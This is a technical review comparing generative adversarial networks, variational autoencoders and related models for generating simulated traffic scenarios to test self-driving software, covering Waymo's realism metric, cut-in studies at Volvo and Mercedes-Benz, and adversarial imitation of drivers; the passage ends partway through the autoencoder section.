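# Generative models for driving scenario synthesis: adversarial networks, autoencoders, autoregressive models and diffusion compared

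## What a driving scenario generator has to produce

A driving scenario generator is a program that produces simulated traffic for testing self-driving software. Each scenario consists of a road layout, the road users on it and their movements over time. One road user is the ego vehicle, the self-driving car under test, and the others, whether vehicles, cyclists or pedestrians, are called agents. The road layout usually comes from a high-definition map, which records the course of every lane, the edges of the road and the positions of crossings and traffic lights. Older simulators move agents by hand-written rules, while newer ones use generative models trained on recorded driving to produce new driving of the same kind.

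Developers need simulated traffic because road driving produces too few of the situations they need to test. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) traces this problem to 2016, when Kalra and Paddock showed that proving safety statistically would take more road miles than any developer could practically drive. Collisions and near misses are also so rare that even large sets of recorded driving contain few of them, a problem Liu and Feng named the "curse of rarity". From 2017 the field moved towards scenario-based testing, in which engineers select typical or dangerous situations and run the software through them, mostly in simulation. Regulators now rely on such tests too. The UN rules on automated driving of June 2026 require manufacturers to ensure that their virtual testing tools meet strict credibility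 criteria (UN News, 2026), and the proposed worldwide regulation summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) asks for a combination of virtual, track and road testing.

### Replay, open loop and closed loop

The easiest way to get a scenario is to replay a recorded drive. The simulator puts the ego vehicle on the same road, and every other road user repeats its recorded movements. This works as long as the new software drives the way the car did in the recording.

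In a typical cut-in, the ego vehicle drives along a motorway at 25 m/s (90 km/h), and a car from the next lane moves in 15 m ahead of it at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The gap closes at 5 m/s, so if both hold their speed, the time to collision is 15 / 5 = 3 s. The ego vehicle needs to brake promptly but fairly gently, with a constant deceleration of 5² / (2 × 15), or about 0.8 m/s². If it starts a second late, with 10 m left, it needs 1.25 m/s². Under UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping, in the text that the legal database Lexploria reproduces, the duty to avoid a car that cuts in depends on the time to collision when that car enters the lane, and applies only if its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 s beforehand.

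Suppose the ego vehicle slowed in the recording to let the other car in, but the software under test holds its speed. The ego vehicle is then further forward than in the recording, perhaps level with the other car, and the replayed car drives into its side. An engineer can learn little from this collision, since a human driver would have looked and waited. Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, call the difference between the recorded and the simulated ego vehicle "pose divergence", and argue that replay heavily overstates how aggressive real drivers are. Hand-written rules err in the other direction. Agents that follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap ahead, give way too readily, so software that pushes into traffic may pass a test it would fail on the road.

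Replay lacks a closed loop. At each time step of a closed-loop simulation, the ego vehicle's software chooses its move and the generator chooses the other agents' moves, both based on everything that has happened so far. The simulator then updates everyone's position on the map, and the next step starts from there. In open loop, the generator produces the whole future at once from the history alone. An open-loop car in the cut-in has its next 8 s fixed before the ego vehicle brakes.

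Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, runs the most widely used public benchmark for simulated traffic and writes the closed-loop requirement as a formula. In simplified notation:

p(e, a | c) = ∏ₜ π(eₜ | past, c) · q(aₜ | past, c)

Here e denotes the ego vehicle's movements, a the agents' movements and c the given information, such as the map. The product runs over the time steps t. The factor π is the ego vehicle's driving software and q is the traffic generator. Both depend on the shared past but, given that past, not on each other. Waymo's *Sim Agents* explains that this separation is meant to let a developer replace π with a new release of the software without changing q.

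Closed-loop simulations differ in how often agents respond to the scene. Montali and colleagues required agents to observe it anew ten times a second, while Waymo now accepts once a second and lets entrants fill in the positions between. At the slower rate, the gap in the cut-in shrinks from 15 m to 10 m before an agent can respond. Entrants have had a reason to prefer this rate, because more frequent updates can lower their scores. When Montali and colleagues raised the update rate of a motion forecasting model trained in open loop from two to ten times a second, its score on the benchmark's 0-to-1 realism scale fell from 0.575 to 0.338. Such a model has limited ability to recover from its own small errors, and more frequent updates give those errors more chances to accumulate.

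### Placing the agents, then moving them

Generating a scenario involves two tasks, and a given model may do only one of them. Scene initialisation places agents on the map and sets their sizes and their starting headings and speeds. The second task is to produce a rollout, which is one simulated continuation of the scene over time. In a cut-in, for example, initialisation might put a car in the next lane, a little ahead of the ego vehicle and 5 m/s slower. The rollout then determines whether and when that car changes lane, and what it does once the ego vehicle is close behind.

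Waymo has one benchmark for continuing a driving scenario and another for creating one. It holds no formal competition in 2026, but Waymo's *Challenges* lists both leaderboards as active. In Sim Agents, the model receives the past second of every agent's motion and only has to continue it. In the other benchmark, which Waymo's *Scenario Generation* describes, the model receives the map, the recent states of the traffic lights, the past second of the ego vehicle's motion, and the number of vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists to create. It has to generate each agent's position, size and motion over 91 time steps.

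A developer who only wants to rerun recorded situations can take the initial scene from the recording and needs only a rollout model. Initialisation matters when the developer wants unrecorded situations or longer simulations. The Sim Agents benchmark leaves out any road user who appears after the start. At 25 m/s the ego vehicle covers 200 m in an 8 s rollout, and new traffic would normally come into view over that distance. Montali and colleagues accept this omission as a simplification in their first version, and note that driving software must also learn to be cautious near places where something hidden may emerge.

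Generators also differ in the form of their output. Most describe each agent as a box with a position, a heading and a size. Others produce what the ego vehicle's sensors would record, chiefly camera images. An agent's position and heading over 80 steps take 320 numbers, while a single full-HD colour image takes about six million. Boxes are enough to test the part of the software that decides how to drive, assuming that objects have been detected correctly, but they cannot expose detection failures. Song, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, cite a case in which Tesla's Autopilot failed to detect a truck against a bright sky. A simulation made of boxes would have given the software the truck's exact position.

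### A probability distribution over scenarios

All these tasks are versions of one mathematical problem. Given information c, the model has to produce x, which is a whole scenario or part of one. It has to learn p(x | c), the probability of each possible x given c, well enough to draw samples from it. The information c may be a fact about the situation, such as the map or the last second of motion, or a request, such as a destination or a collision. The model families differ a good deal in how they take in facts and requests.

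A driving scenario generator has to produce several possible futures rather than a single best prediction. Suppose half of all drivers in the next lane would move in ahead of the ego vehicle and half would stay where they are. The average of these two futures is a car straddling the lane marking, which almost no driver does. A test also needs the less likely futures, because those tend to cause problems.

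Four families of model can generate driving scenarios. A generative adversarial network trains a generator, which turns random numbers into scenarios, against a discriminator, which learns to tell those scenarios from recorded ones. A variational autoencoder learns to compress each recorded scenario into a latent, a short vector of numbers, and to rebuild the scenario from it. Decoding a newly drawn latent then produces a new scenario. An autoregressive model builds a scenario one agent or one moment at a time, drawing each piece from a distribution that depends on the pieces already in place. A diffusion model learns to remove noise added to recorded scenarios, and generates a new scenario by starting from pure noise and removing it over a series of steps.

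The mix of model families has changed quickly. Song and colleagues searched the literature in spring 2025 and found 91 studies that used generative AI to test self-driving systems, 77 of them from 2023 or later. The largest group, 33 studies, used language models, typically to turn a written description of a situation into a script that a simulator can run. Diffusion models appear in 28 studies and adversarial networks in 16. Autoencoders appear in 11, often as one component of a larger system, and the survey's catch-all category includes seven autoregressive models. Some studies combine families and are counted more than once. The studies from 2018 to 2022 used adversarial networks, autoencoders and a few custom models, but no diffusion or language models.

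These counts measure popularity only within testing research. Song and colleagues included only studies whose stated purpose was testing, which leaves out work on simulated traffic done for other purposes. Their diffusion group also includes studies that alter camera images, for instance by changing the weather, without moving any vehicles.

### The realism meta-metric

Researchers usually compare the realism of generators using the realism meta-metric, the 0-to-1 score of Waymo's simulation benchmarks. Collision rate alone is a poor measure because agents that never move never collide, and distance from the recorded path penalizes a simulated driver who does something different but equally sensible. A recording contains only one future for each past, while realism is a property of the whole range of possible futures. Waymo's metric therefore samples many futures from the generator to estimate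 that range, then calculates how probable the recorded future is under it.

The source data, described in Waymo's *Motion*, consist of 103,354 recorded segments of 20 s each, with map data and object positions recorded at 10 Hz. For each test case, the generator receives the map, the traffic lights and about 1 s of history. It returns 32 rollouts of 8 s at 10 Hz (80 steps each) for every road user present at the start, including the ego vehicle. The scoring program then reduces each agent's movement to ten features, of which four describe motion, three describe interaction with other road users, and three describe adherence to the map.

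For each feature, the program sorts the simulated values into histogram bins. The likelihood is the share of simulated values in the bin that contains the recorded value. In a simplified example with a single moment, the car that cuts in was recorded at 20 m/s. If 8 of the 32 rollouts give it a speed in the same bin, the likelihood is 8 / 32 = 0.25. The program then applies smoothing, adding 0.1 to the count in every bin so that no bin is empty. With ten bins, the likelihood becomes 8.1 / 33, or about 0.245.

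The actual calculation, which Cornelisse explains in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, puts an agent's speeds from all rollouts and time steps into one histogram. With 32 rollouts of 80 steps each, the histogram holds roughly 2,560 values, so a likelihood of 0.25 means that about 640 of them fall in the bin that contains the recorded speed. Montali and colleagues chose to pool the values so that a generator need not reproduce a manoeuvre at exactly the recorded second. As a result, the score ignores timing, and a car that brakes at the start of the rollout can score as well as one that brakes at the end.

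Each recorded time step now has a likelihood, pₜ. The program averages their logarithms over the T valid steps and converts back:

m = exp( (1/T) · Σₜ ln pₜ )

This kind of average penalizes unlikely steps heavily. If 79 of 80 steps have a likelihood of 0.25 and one falls in an empty bin, where smoothing leaves about 0.00004, m drops from 0.25 to 0.22. Collisions and off-road driving are scored differently, because each rollout gives one yes or no per agent. If the recorded car did not collide and neither did 24 of the 32 simulated ones, the likelihood before smoothing is 0.75.

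The last step is a weighted sum over the features. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) sets out the weights of the 2025 version:

| Group | Features and weights | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Motion | speed 0.05, acceleration 0.05, turning speed 0.05, turning acceleration 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Interaction | collision 0.25, distance to nearest object 0.10, time to collision 0.10 | 0.45 |
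| Map | off-road driving 0.25, distance to road edge 0.05, running a red light 0.05 | 0.35 |

The same work introduces a simulator called SMART-R1, which scores 0.786 in total. Interaction features contribute 0.365 of this, map features 0.322, and motion features, whose likelihoods are between 0.39 and 0.66, only 0.099. Collision and off-road driving alone, where its likelihoods are 0.97 and 0.96, contribute 0.48. A generator can therefore be mediocre at human-like acceleration and lose very little of its total score.

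The scale is also narrower than 0 to 1 suggests. If a recorded car accelerates steadily and spends equal time in each of four speed bins, 32 perfect copies of the recording get a likelihood of only 0.25 at every moment, because the pooled histogram spreads over the four bins. Montali and colleagues found that recorded drives scored 0.722 under the 2023 rules. In a later reimplementation, PufferDrive's *Waymo Open Sim Agent Challenge (WOSAC) benchmark*, recorded drives score about 0.83 and agents that move at random about 0.49, so most of the useful range lies between those two figures. Scores from different years cannot be compared safely, because Waymo has changed the features, the weights and the way it detects collisions. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports that SUMO, a traffic simulator that runs on hand-written rules, scored 0.653 on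 the 2024 version, a score comparable only with others from 2024.

Waymo changes one step for the scenario generation benchmark. The program builds its histograms over all the agents in the scene together, because a car generated by the model has no counterpart in the recording.

Cornelisse mainly criticizes the two heavily weighted yes-or-no features, collisions and off-road driving. She copied recorded drives 32 times and inserted artificial collisions. One collision in every rollout cut the score from 0.82 to 0.57, while a collision at every time step of a single rollout hardly changed it. In 5,000 scenarios from Waymo's training data, she found a collision in 4.2% of the recorded paths and off-road driving in 16.3%, and she attributed nearly all of the collisions to labelling errors. Exact copies of the recorded drives with every collision and off-road event deleted scored 0.72, which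 would have placed them 35th of 36 on the leaderboard.

Part of this objection is weaker for simulated traffic, because real drivers do get distracted and hit things. Montali and colleagues warn that a generator tuned to avoid every collision leaves out the rare events most needed for testing. But the metric also rewards a generator for reproducing box overlaps caused by labelling errors rather than driver mistakes.

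## The case for generative adversarial networks

Cornelisse's criticisms of the realism meta-metric concern its hand-chosen features and weights. A generative adversarial network can train without these because its discriminator learns its own test of realism. That learned test is the main argument for this family of models.

### The adversarial game

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the method. The generator G maps a vector of random numbers z to a scenario, and the discriminator D gives any scenario x a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that x is a recording. Both networks train on the same quantity:

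min_G max_D V = E[ln D(x)] + E[ln(1 − D(G(z)))]

The first average is over recorded scenarios and the second over generated ones. Training alternates between updating D, which raises V by pushing D's output towards 1 for recordings and towards 0 for generated scenarios, and updating G, which lowers V by making generated scenarios that D rates more highly. The generator never trains on recordings directly. It learns only from the slope of D, which shows how the rating would change if, say, the car cut in half a metre further ahead.

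For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator is

D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

where p_data is the distribution of recordings and p_g that of generated scenarios. Suppose a quarter of recorded cut-ins but only a twentieth of generated ones start with a gap near 15 m. The best discriminator then gives such cut-ins 0.25 / 0.30, or about 0.83, and the generator can lower V by producing more of them. Once the two distributions coincide, D* is ½ everywhere and V is −ln 4. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that this is the only optimum. Elsewhere, V under the best discriminator exceeds −ln 4 by twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of difference that is 0 for identical distributions and ln 2 for distributions that do not overlap.

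Early in training, generated scenarios are so poor that the discriminator D rejects nearly all of them, and the gradient of ln(1 − D) with respect to D's raw output is close to zero. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore trained the generator G to raise ln D instead. At D = 0.01, this makes the gradient 99 times as large.

Advocates cite two practical benefits of this set-up. A discriminator can accept any behaviour that resembles recorded driving, whereas a distance-based loss penalises every departure from the recorded path. The discriminator can also reject a path that averages two possible futures and so straddles two lanes, because such paths rarely appear in recordings. The second benefit is that generation takes little computation, because G produces a sample in a single forward pass, while diffusion and autoregressive models need many.

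### The Wasserstein variant

The Jensen-Shannon divergence does not measure how far apart two distributions are if they do not overlap. Suppose every recorded cut-in starts with a gap of exactly 15 m and every generated one with 25 m. The divergence is ln 2, and it is still ln 2 if the generator improves to 16 m, so training on it does not reward the improvement. *Recognition and Synthesis of Object Transport Motion* (2020) gives the general form of this example. The Wasserstein distance is the least total of probability mass times distance moved needed to turn one distribution into the other, so the same improvement reduces it from 10 m to 1 m.

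*Wasserstein GAN* (2017) turned this distance into a training objective. It replaces the discriminator with a critic, a network that returns an unbounded score f(x) instead of a probability. The critic learns to maximize its average score on recordings minus its average score on generated scenarios. The maximum of this difference over all functions whose slope never exceeds 1 equals the Wasserstein distance. The paper reports that the two networks no longer need careful balancing, that the generator leaves out far fewer kinds of data, and that the loss tracks sample quality, so engineers can see whether training is working.

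The original method enforced the slope limit by clipping every weight of the critic to a small range, which also weakens the critic. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) replaced clipping with a penalty on slopes that differ from 1. This version, WGAN-GP, made a visible difference in the best-documented driving application.

### Volvo's cut-ins

*A Deep Learning Framework for Generation and Analysis of Driving Scenario Trajectories* (Demetriou et al., 2020) uses drives recorded by Volvo Cars. Hand-written rules extract the cut-ins, defined as a car coming up from the left lane, overtaking, moving into the ego vehicle's lane and staying in front for at least 2 s. Each cut-in is a sequence of the car's lateral and longitudinal positions relative to the ego vehicle, sampled at 10 Hz.

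The cut-ins last from 3 to 7 s, so their length varies from 30 to 70 steps, which most networks handle badly. Padding the short ones with a filler value fails because any pair of coordinates is a possible position. The team grouped trajectories of equal length for training and compared two designs:

- RC-GAN uses recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and carry a memory forward. The requested length is an extra input at every step, and the discriminator rates each step separately. A user can ask for, say, a 4 s cut-in and gets a complete manoeuvre rather than a truncated longer one.
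- AE-GAN first trains an autoencoder to compress each trajectory into a latent of 32 or 64 numbers. The adversarial network then generates only latents. A separate small network estimates the length that belongs to each latent, and the decoder turns both into a trajectory.

With the original adversarial loss, AE-GAN worked for cut-ins lasting 3 to 5 s but produced no meaningful results for the full range of 3 to 7 s. Switching to WGAN-GP solved this, while a deeper network brought little improvement.

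To score the results, the team computed distances with dynamic time warping, which aligns two trajectories in time before comparing them. Matching is the average distance from each generated trajectory to the nearest real one. Coverage is the share of real trajectories that are the nearest neighbour of at least one generated trajectory, with four generated trajectories for every real one. A generator that repeats one perfect cut-in would score well on matching and terribly on coverage. The team also paired generated and real trajectories one to one so as to minimize the total distance. Comparing real trajectories with other real ones gave the baseline. The figures are averages over five runs:

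| Set | Matching (lower is closer) | Coverage | One-to-one distance | One-to-one, closest 75% of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 43.3 | 0.875 | 75.2 | 36.1 |
| RC-GAN | 30.4 | 0.66 | 430.3 | 138.6 |
| AE-GAN (3 to 5 s only) | 53.3 | 0.42 | 358.7 | 130.0 |
| AE-GAN with WGAN-GP | 44.7 | 0.56 | 229.9 | 79.3 |

RC-GAN has the best coverage of the three generators, and its matching score is better than that of real data. Demetriou and colleagues attribute this to RC-GAN omitting less common cut-ins, since trajectories near the common ones are easily matched to a close neighbour. The one-to-one distance, which pairs each generated trajectory with a different real one, is almost six times the real-data baseline for RC-GAN and about three times for the WGAN-GP version. The WGAN-GP version also produces smoother paths, and the team suggested that it might be preferable in practice.

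All the generators miss a good part of the real variety, and the measures do not show which part. This matters because decelerating cut-ins are the more dangerous kind and the minority in Volvo's data, though both designs did produce some. The format also limits how developers can use the output. Positions relative to the ego vehicle mix the two drivers' choices together, and generation is open loop, so the car cutting in cannot respond to the software under test.

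Later cut-in generators replaced the recurrent networks with transformers, which use attention to relate every moment of a sequence to every other. One of these is LC-GAN, by Fang and others. As Song and colleagues describe it, the generator turns random numbers into a sequence of trajectory points for a highway cut-in, and adds a module to capture motion patterns over time and an attention mechanism to make the path smoother. *SceGAN*, which combines a transformer with an autoencoder and an adversarial network, achieved better data fidelity than two recurrent models, AE-GAN and TimeGAN. Wider comparisons are hard because, as Zhou and colleagues note, the field has no standard measures for scenarios made by adversarial networks.

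### Judging a driver in closed loop

A discriminator can also score a driving policy, a network that selects each agent's next action based on the agent's surroundings. This method, called adversarial imitation, produces agents that can respond to the ego vehicle.

The simpler alternative, behavioural cloning, trains the policy to predict the recorded driver's next action. Small errors then accumulate. A car that drifts slightly towards the edge of the road enters a situation that human drivers rarely get into, predicts worse there, and drifts further. Kuefler, Morton and colleagues (2017), in *Imitating Driver Behavior with Generative Adversarial Networks*, addressed this on two American highways, US 101 in Los Angeles and Interstate 80 near San Francisco, with 45 minutes of recorded traffic from each. Their policy drove in simulation for 10 s at a time, and the discriminator compared its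 situations and actions with the recorded ones. Each step earned the policy a reward:

r = −ln(1 − D)

An action rated 0.1 gets a reward of about 0.1, and one rated 0.9 gets 2.3. Reinforcement learning then improves the driving by adjusting the policy to collect more reward over time. The reward is defined for any situation, including ones that no human driver got into, so the policy can learn to steer back to its lane.

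Cloning predicted better for about the first 2 s, after which its errors grew. The cloned policies left the road, while the adversarial ones stayed on it for extended stretches and had the lowest collision rates of the learned models. Their lane-change rate was also closer to human driving than that of any other model tested. But the best adversarial model swung between small left and right steering corrections on straight road, and it rarely braked hard. Its collision rate was about the same as that of a rule-based controller that should never collide. Kuefler and colleagues suspected that the collisions came from the surrounding traffic, which mostly replayed its recorded movements and could not fully react.

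On busier roads and with more varied manoeuvres, adversarially trained agents still collided often. *Symphony* (Igl, Kim and colleagues, 2022), a system from Waymo, uses the discriminator during simulation as well as in training. It simulates 16 versions of the future in parallel, and every 2 s it drops the half that the discriminator rates less realistic and duplicates the rest. In 10 s simulations on Waymo's own data, with a learned policy driving the ego vehicle and one other car, this cut the share of runs with a collision from 16.7% to 1.8% for a policy trained by behaviour cloning and from 5.3% to 3.0% for an adversarially trained one. Replayed recordings had a collision rate of 1.0%, partly because of perception errors.

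The pruning removed variety along with the collisions. Right turns became too rare because the surviving futures tended to be the easiest to simulate. Igl and colleagues therefore had a separate network draw a route for each agent at the start, in the proportions found in the recordings, and used the same route in all 16 versions, so that pruning could no longer favour easy routes. On Waymo's data, the mismatch between simulated and recorded turns (in thousandths of a divergence score) rose from 2.8 to 5.3 with pruning and fell to 1.2 when routes were added. On the public Waymo data, it rose from 1.3 to 5.8 and fell only to 2.8.

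Pruning is also a problem for testing because it keeps or discards earlier actions based on later events, which conflicts with Waymo's requirement that traffic depend only on the shared past. If real driving software controlled the ego vehicle, Symphony might also discard the futures in which that software causes a crash.

*DecompGAIL* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different failure, which appears when every agent in the scene learns at once. Suppose one car drives well while two neighbouring cars collide. A discriminator that sees the whole neighbourhood rates the good driver poorly because recordings almost never contain such a crash, so training penalizes good driving. The number of neighbour pairs that can mislead the discriminator grows roughly with the square of the number of neighbours, from 10 pairs among 5 neighbours to 190 among 20. The team confirmed that a standard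 discriminator became less stable when shown more neighbours.

DecompGAIL splits the discriminator into a part that rates an agent against the map and a part that rates it against one neighbour at a time. Neither part takes the neighbours' interactions with each other as input. Each neighbour's rating is weighted by 10 · exp(−d / 2.5), where d is the distance in metres, so a car 5 m away has a weight of 1.35 and one 10 m away only 0.18. Each agent also receives a share of its neighbours' rewards, which discourages it from raising its own reward in ways that lower theirs.

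The underlying policy is SMART, an autoregressive traffic model first trained by behaviour cloning. Adversarial fine-tuning raised its realism meta-metric from 0.7836 to 0.7889 on 880 validation scenarios, mostly by reducing unrealistic collisions. The score was 0.7801 without the map part of the discriminator and 0.7772 without the neighbour part, both lower than with no adversarial training.

### Objections and replies

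The oldest objection is mode collapse, in which the generator maps many different random inputs to much the same output, so whole kinds of scenario disappear. Suppose 80% of recorded cut-ins pull away from the ego vehicle and 20% brake, and the generator produces only the first kind. The best possible discriminator rates pulling away at 0.8 / 1.8, or 0.44, and braking at 1. But the generator learns only from the ratings of scenarios it produces, so the high rating for braking has no effect on it. The Wasserstein loss reduces the problem and fixed routes work around it, but the Volvo coverage figures show that a good deal remains even with WGAN-GP.

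Critics also point to unstable training. The proof that the game reaches its optimum assumes that training adjusts the distributions directly. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on adversarial networks explains that the proof does not carry over to real networks, because training can change only their weights. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still describes the usual remedies as practical methods rather than exact solvers. In driving, *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) lists instability, mode collapse, sensitivity to the discriminator's design and difficulty in scaling to many agents. Demetriou and colleagues themselves cite a variational autoencoder for pairs of vehicles that proved more stable than an adversarial network. The usual reply is to start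 training from a model that already drives well, as Guo and colleagues did.

An adversarial network also gives no usable likelihood. It can generate a cut-in but not the probability of that cut-in, which anyone estimating real-world risk would want to know. Goodfellow and colleagues estimated likelihoods by placing a small Gaussian around each sample, and conceded that this works poorly for high-dimensional data. The realism meta-metric avoids the problem because it needs only samples. The objection is also weaker for adversarial imitation. In DecompGAIL, the policy assigns an explicit probability to every motion token, and the discriminator only shapes those probabilities.

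The last objection is that a plain generator maps random numbers to scenarios but not the other way round, so a developer cannot take a recorded near miss, find its input and vary it slightly. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested training an extra network for the reverse direction. AE-GAN has an encoder, which the Volvo team used to group trajectories and find unusual ones, but that encoder comes from the model's autoencoder, so this only partly answers the objection.

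### Adversarial training in 2025 and 2026

In most recent driving work, the adversarial loss is one part of a larger system. Five of the 16 adversarial studies in Song and colleagues' survey pair the network with an autoencoder, and several others alter or render camera images. *Physics Informed Multi-task Joint Generative Learning for Arterial Vehicle Trajectory Reconstruction* (2025) estimates where vehicles change lane on city roads with a module called LC-GAN, which is unrelated to the cut-in generator of the same name. In *Knowledge-Data-Dual-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Control in Mixed Traffic* (2026), a small adversarial network outputs the probabilities of moving left, staying in lane or moving right, and a controller trained by reinforcement learning uses them. The network's generator trains on an ordinary supervised loss as well as the adversarial one.

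Adversarial imitation remains the most active use of adversarial networks. *Generative Modeling of Adversarial Lane-Change Scenario* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies it to risky lane changes. *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation* (2025) describes a problem with one common form of the reward, which turns negative when the discriminator classifies driving as simulated. If the reward is −0.5 per step, driving for 80 steps totals −40 while crashing at step 10 totals only −5, so agents learn to end the simulation early. The remedy is an offset that keeps the average reward at a chosen level however accurate the discriminator becomes.

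The main alternative to a learned discriminator is now to use the realism meta-metric itself as the reward. *RLFTSim* (2026) does this, fine-tuning a pre-trained traffic model in closed loop much as DecompGAIL does. Guo and colleagues report 2025 Waymo leaderboard scores of 0.7864 for DecompGAIL, 0.7857 for an earlier version of RLFTSim and 0.7814 for the smaller SMART model without fine-tuning. DecompGAIL therefore matched a model trained directly on the metric, although it did not use the metric as a reward and the team only tuned its distance weights against it. This is good evidence that a learned discriminator can capture much of what the hand-made metric measures. However, because the metric does not change during training, RLFTSim has no second network to keep in balance.

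## The case for variational autoencoders

A variational autoencoder includes an encoder, which a plain adversarial network lacks. A developer can therefore encode a recorded near miss, change one number in its latent vector, and decode the result to get a variation of the original. Systems such as STRIVE search the latent space for scenarios that end in crashes. Training is also simpler than for an adversarial network, because the encoder and decoder minimize a shared loss instead of competing.

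### The training objective

An ordinary autoencoder maps each recorded scenario x to one latent vector z and rebuilds x from it. *A Gentle Introduction and Tutorial on Deep Generative Models in Transportation Research* (Choi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) explains that the variational version returns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each latent dimension, and that training draws z from that Gaussian. The decoder therefore has to rebuild the scenario from many nearby values of z, so latents between the recorded ones are more likely to decode to sensible driving too. To generate a new scenario, the model draws z from a fixed distribution called the prior, usually a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and decodes it.

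Ideally, training would maximize p(x), the probability of the recorded scenarios under the model. Calculating it would mean adding up the contributions of every possible latent, so training maximizes a lower bound instead:

ln p(x) ≥ E[ln p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The first term measures how well the decoder rebuilds x from latents that the encoder q supplies. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a penalty on encoder outputs that stray from the prior. For one latent dimension with the usual prior it is

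KL = ½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

If the encoder gives a cut-in a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the penalty is ½ (1 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.39), or about 0.82 nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms. If the encoder returns mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every scenario, the penalty is zero, but the latent contains no information about the scenario.

Random draws would normally block training because gradients cannot pass through them. Writing the draw as z = μ + σε, where ε comes from a standard Gaussian, avoids this because the gradient can reach the encoder through μ and σ. With ε = −0.6, the cut-in above gets z = 1 − 0.3 = 0.7.

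Many models multiply the penalty by a weight β, which turns the method into a β-VAE. Mammen, Kayatas and Bestle (2025), in *Evaluation of Different Generative Models*, describe how raising β organizes the latent space better but makes the rebuilt recordings less accurate. With β = 1, the bound gives a minimum probability for a recorded scenario, which a plain adversarial network cannot provide.

### Several futures from one past

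Traffic simulation mostly uses the conditional variational autoencoder, whose encoder and decoder also receive the given information c, such as the map and the last second of motion. During training, the encoder also receives the recorded future. At generation time there is no future to encode, so the model draws z from the prior and decodes it together with c. In many versions the prior is a network that takes c as input.

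Suppose the car in the next lane cuts in ahead of the ego vehicle in half of the recordings and stays in its lane in the other half. Suppose also that the model has a single latent dimension, z, and that the encoder places the cut-ins around +1 and the other futures around −1, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. A draw of 1.2 then produces a cut-in, and a draw of −0.7 produces a car that stays in its lane. Thirty-two draws give 32 futures from one past, and smaller differences in z can determine details such as how early the car moves.

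### Contests with adversarial networks

As early as 2018, Krajewski, Moers and colleagues compared the two families in *Data-Driven Maneuver Modeling using Generative Adversarial Networks and Variational Autoencoder*. They modelled German highway manoeuvres with a β-VAE and with InfoGAN, an adversarial network whose training also rewards a strong statistical link between some of its inputs and its output. Demetriou and colleagues judged the results of both models satisfactory, but saw the use of drone data as a limitation.

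The other early comparison favoured the autoencoder more clearly. Ding, Wang and Zhao (2018), in *A New Multi-vehicle Trajectory Generator to Simulate Vehicle-to-Vehicle Encounters*, used GPS recordings from about 3,500 vehicles in a University of Michigan programme. Their generator is a β-VAE with ten latent dimensions. Its encoder processes the paths of two vehicles forwards and backwards in time. Its decoder has a branch for each vehicle, and the branches exchange information at every step. The team compared this model with InfoGAN and a simpler β-VAE.

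InfoGAN suffered from mode collapse, and changing some of its inputs had almost no effect on the paths. The simpler β-VAE produced varied paths, but some contained circles or turns too sharp for a real car. The new generator's paths were smoother. To test stability, Ding and colleagues varied one latent dimension at a time, decoded the result, encoded it again and checked which dimensions had changed. Only the varied dimension changed in the new generator, but in the simpler β-VAE, varying one dimension also changed two others, and two dimensions carried no information.

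This evidence comes mainly from plots of selected samples. In both autoencoders, the latents varied much more after the round trip than before it, and Ding and colleagues took this as a sign that neither was robust enough. They also stretched or compressed every encounter to 50 points and rescaled its positions to between −1 and 1, so a generated encounter has a shape but no duration or size in metres.

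Mammen, Kayatas and Bestle ran a larger comparison at Mercedes-Benz, using over 8,000 cut-ins recorded on the road. They trained four models on about 2,000 of these, then used each model to generate as many cut-ins as the full set contains. One of the four, TimeGAN, trains its adversarial generator in the latent space of an autoencoder. The nearest-match score in the table is the average distance from each generated cut-in to the closest real one, plus the variance of the distances from each real cut-in to the closest generated one. The one-to-one distance is the same kind of measure the Volvo team used.

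| Model | Nearest-match score | One-to-one distance | Training time | Generation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 0.155 | 0.246 | 10 min | 11.5 ms |
| Plain adversarial network | 0.253 | 0.326 | 2 h 48 min | 4.6 ms |
| WGAN-GP | 0.254 | 0.298 | 2 h 55 min | 4.5 ms |
| TimeGAN | 0.265 | 0.344 | 19 h 45 min | 129 ms |

Lower is better in every column. The autoencoder was also the only model whose paths were smooth enough for simulation without further processing. All four models reproduced the lateral positions well, but the plain adversarial network and TimeGAN missed whole peaks in the distribution of speeds.

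The autoencoder's lead is large, though the test was narrow. Each model generated only the lateral position and speed of one car, in open loop. The real cut-ins used for scoring included those used for training. Two members of the team had already published an autoencoder for cut-ins, so they probably had more experience with that design than with the others.

### Blurred samples and richer priors

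Critics of variational autoencoders mainly object that their samples are blurred averages. Choi and colleagues note that adversarial autoencoders, which replace the Kullback-Leibler penalty with a discriminator, produce sharper results than standard ones, especially for images.

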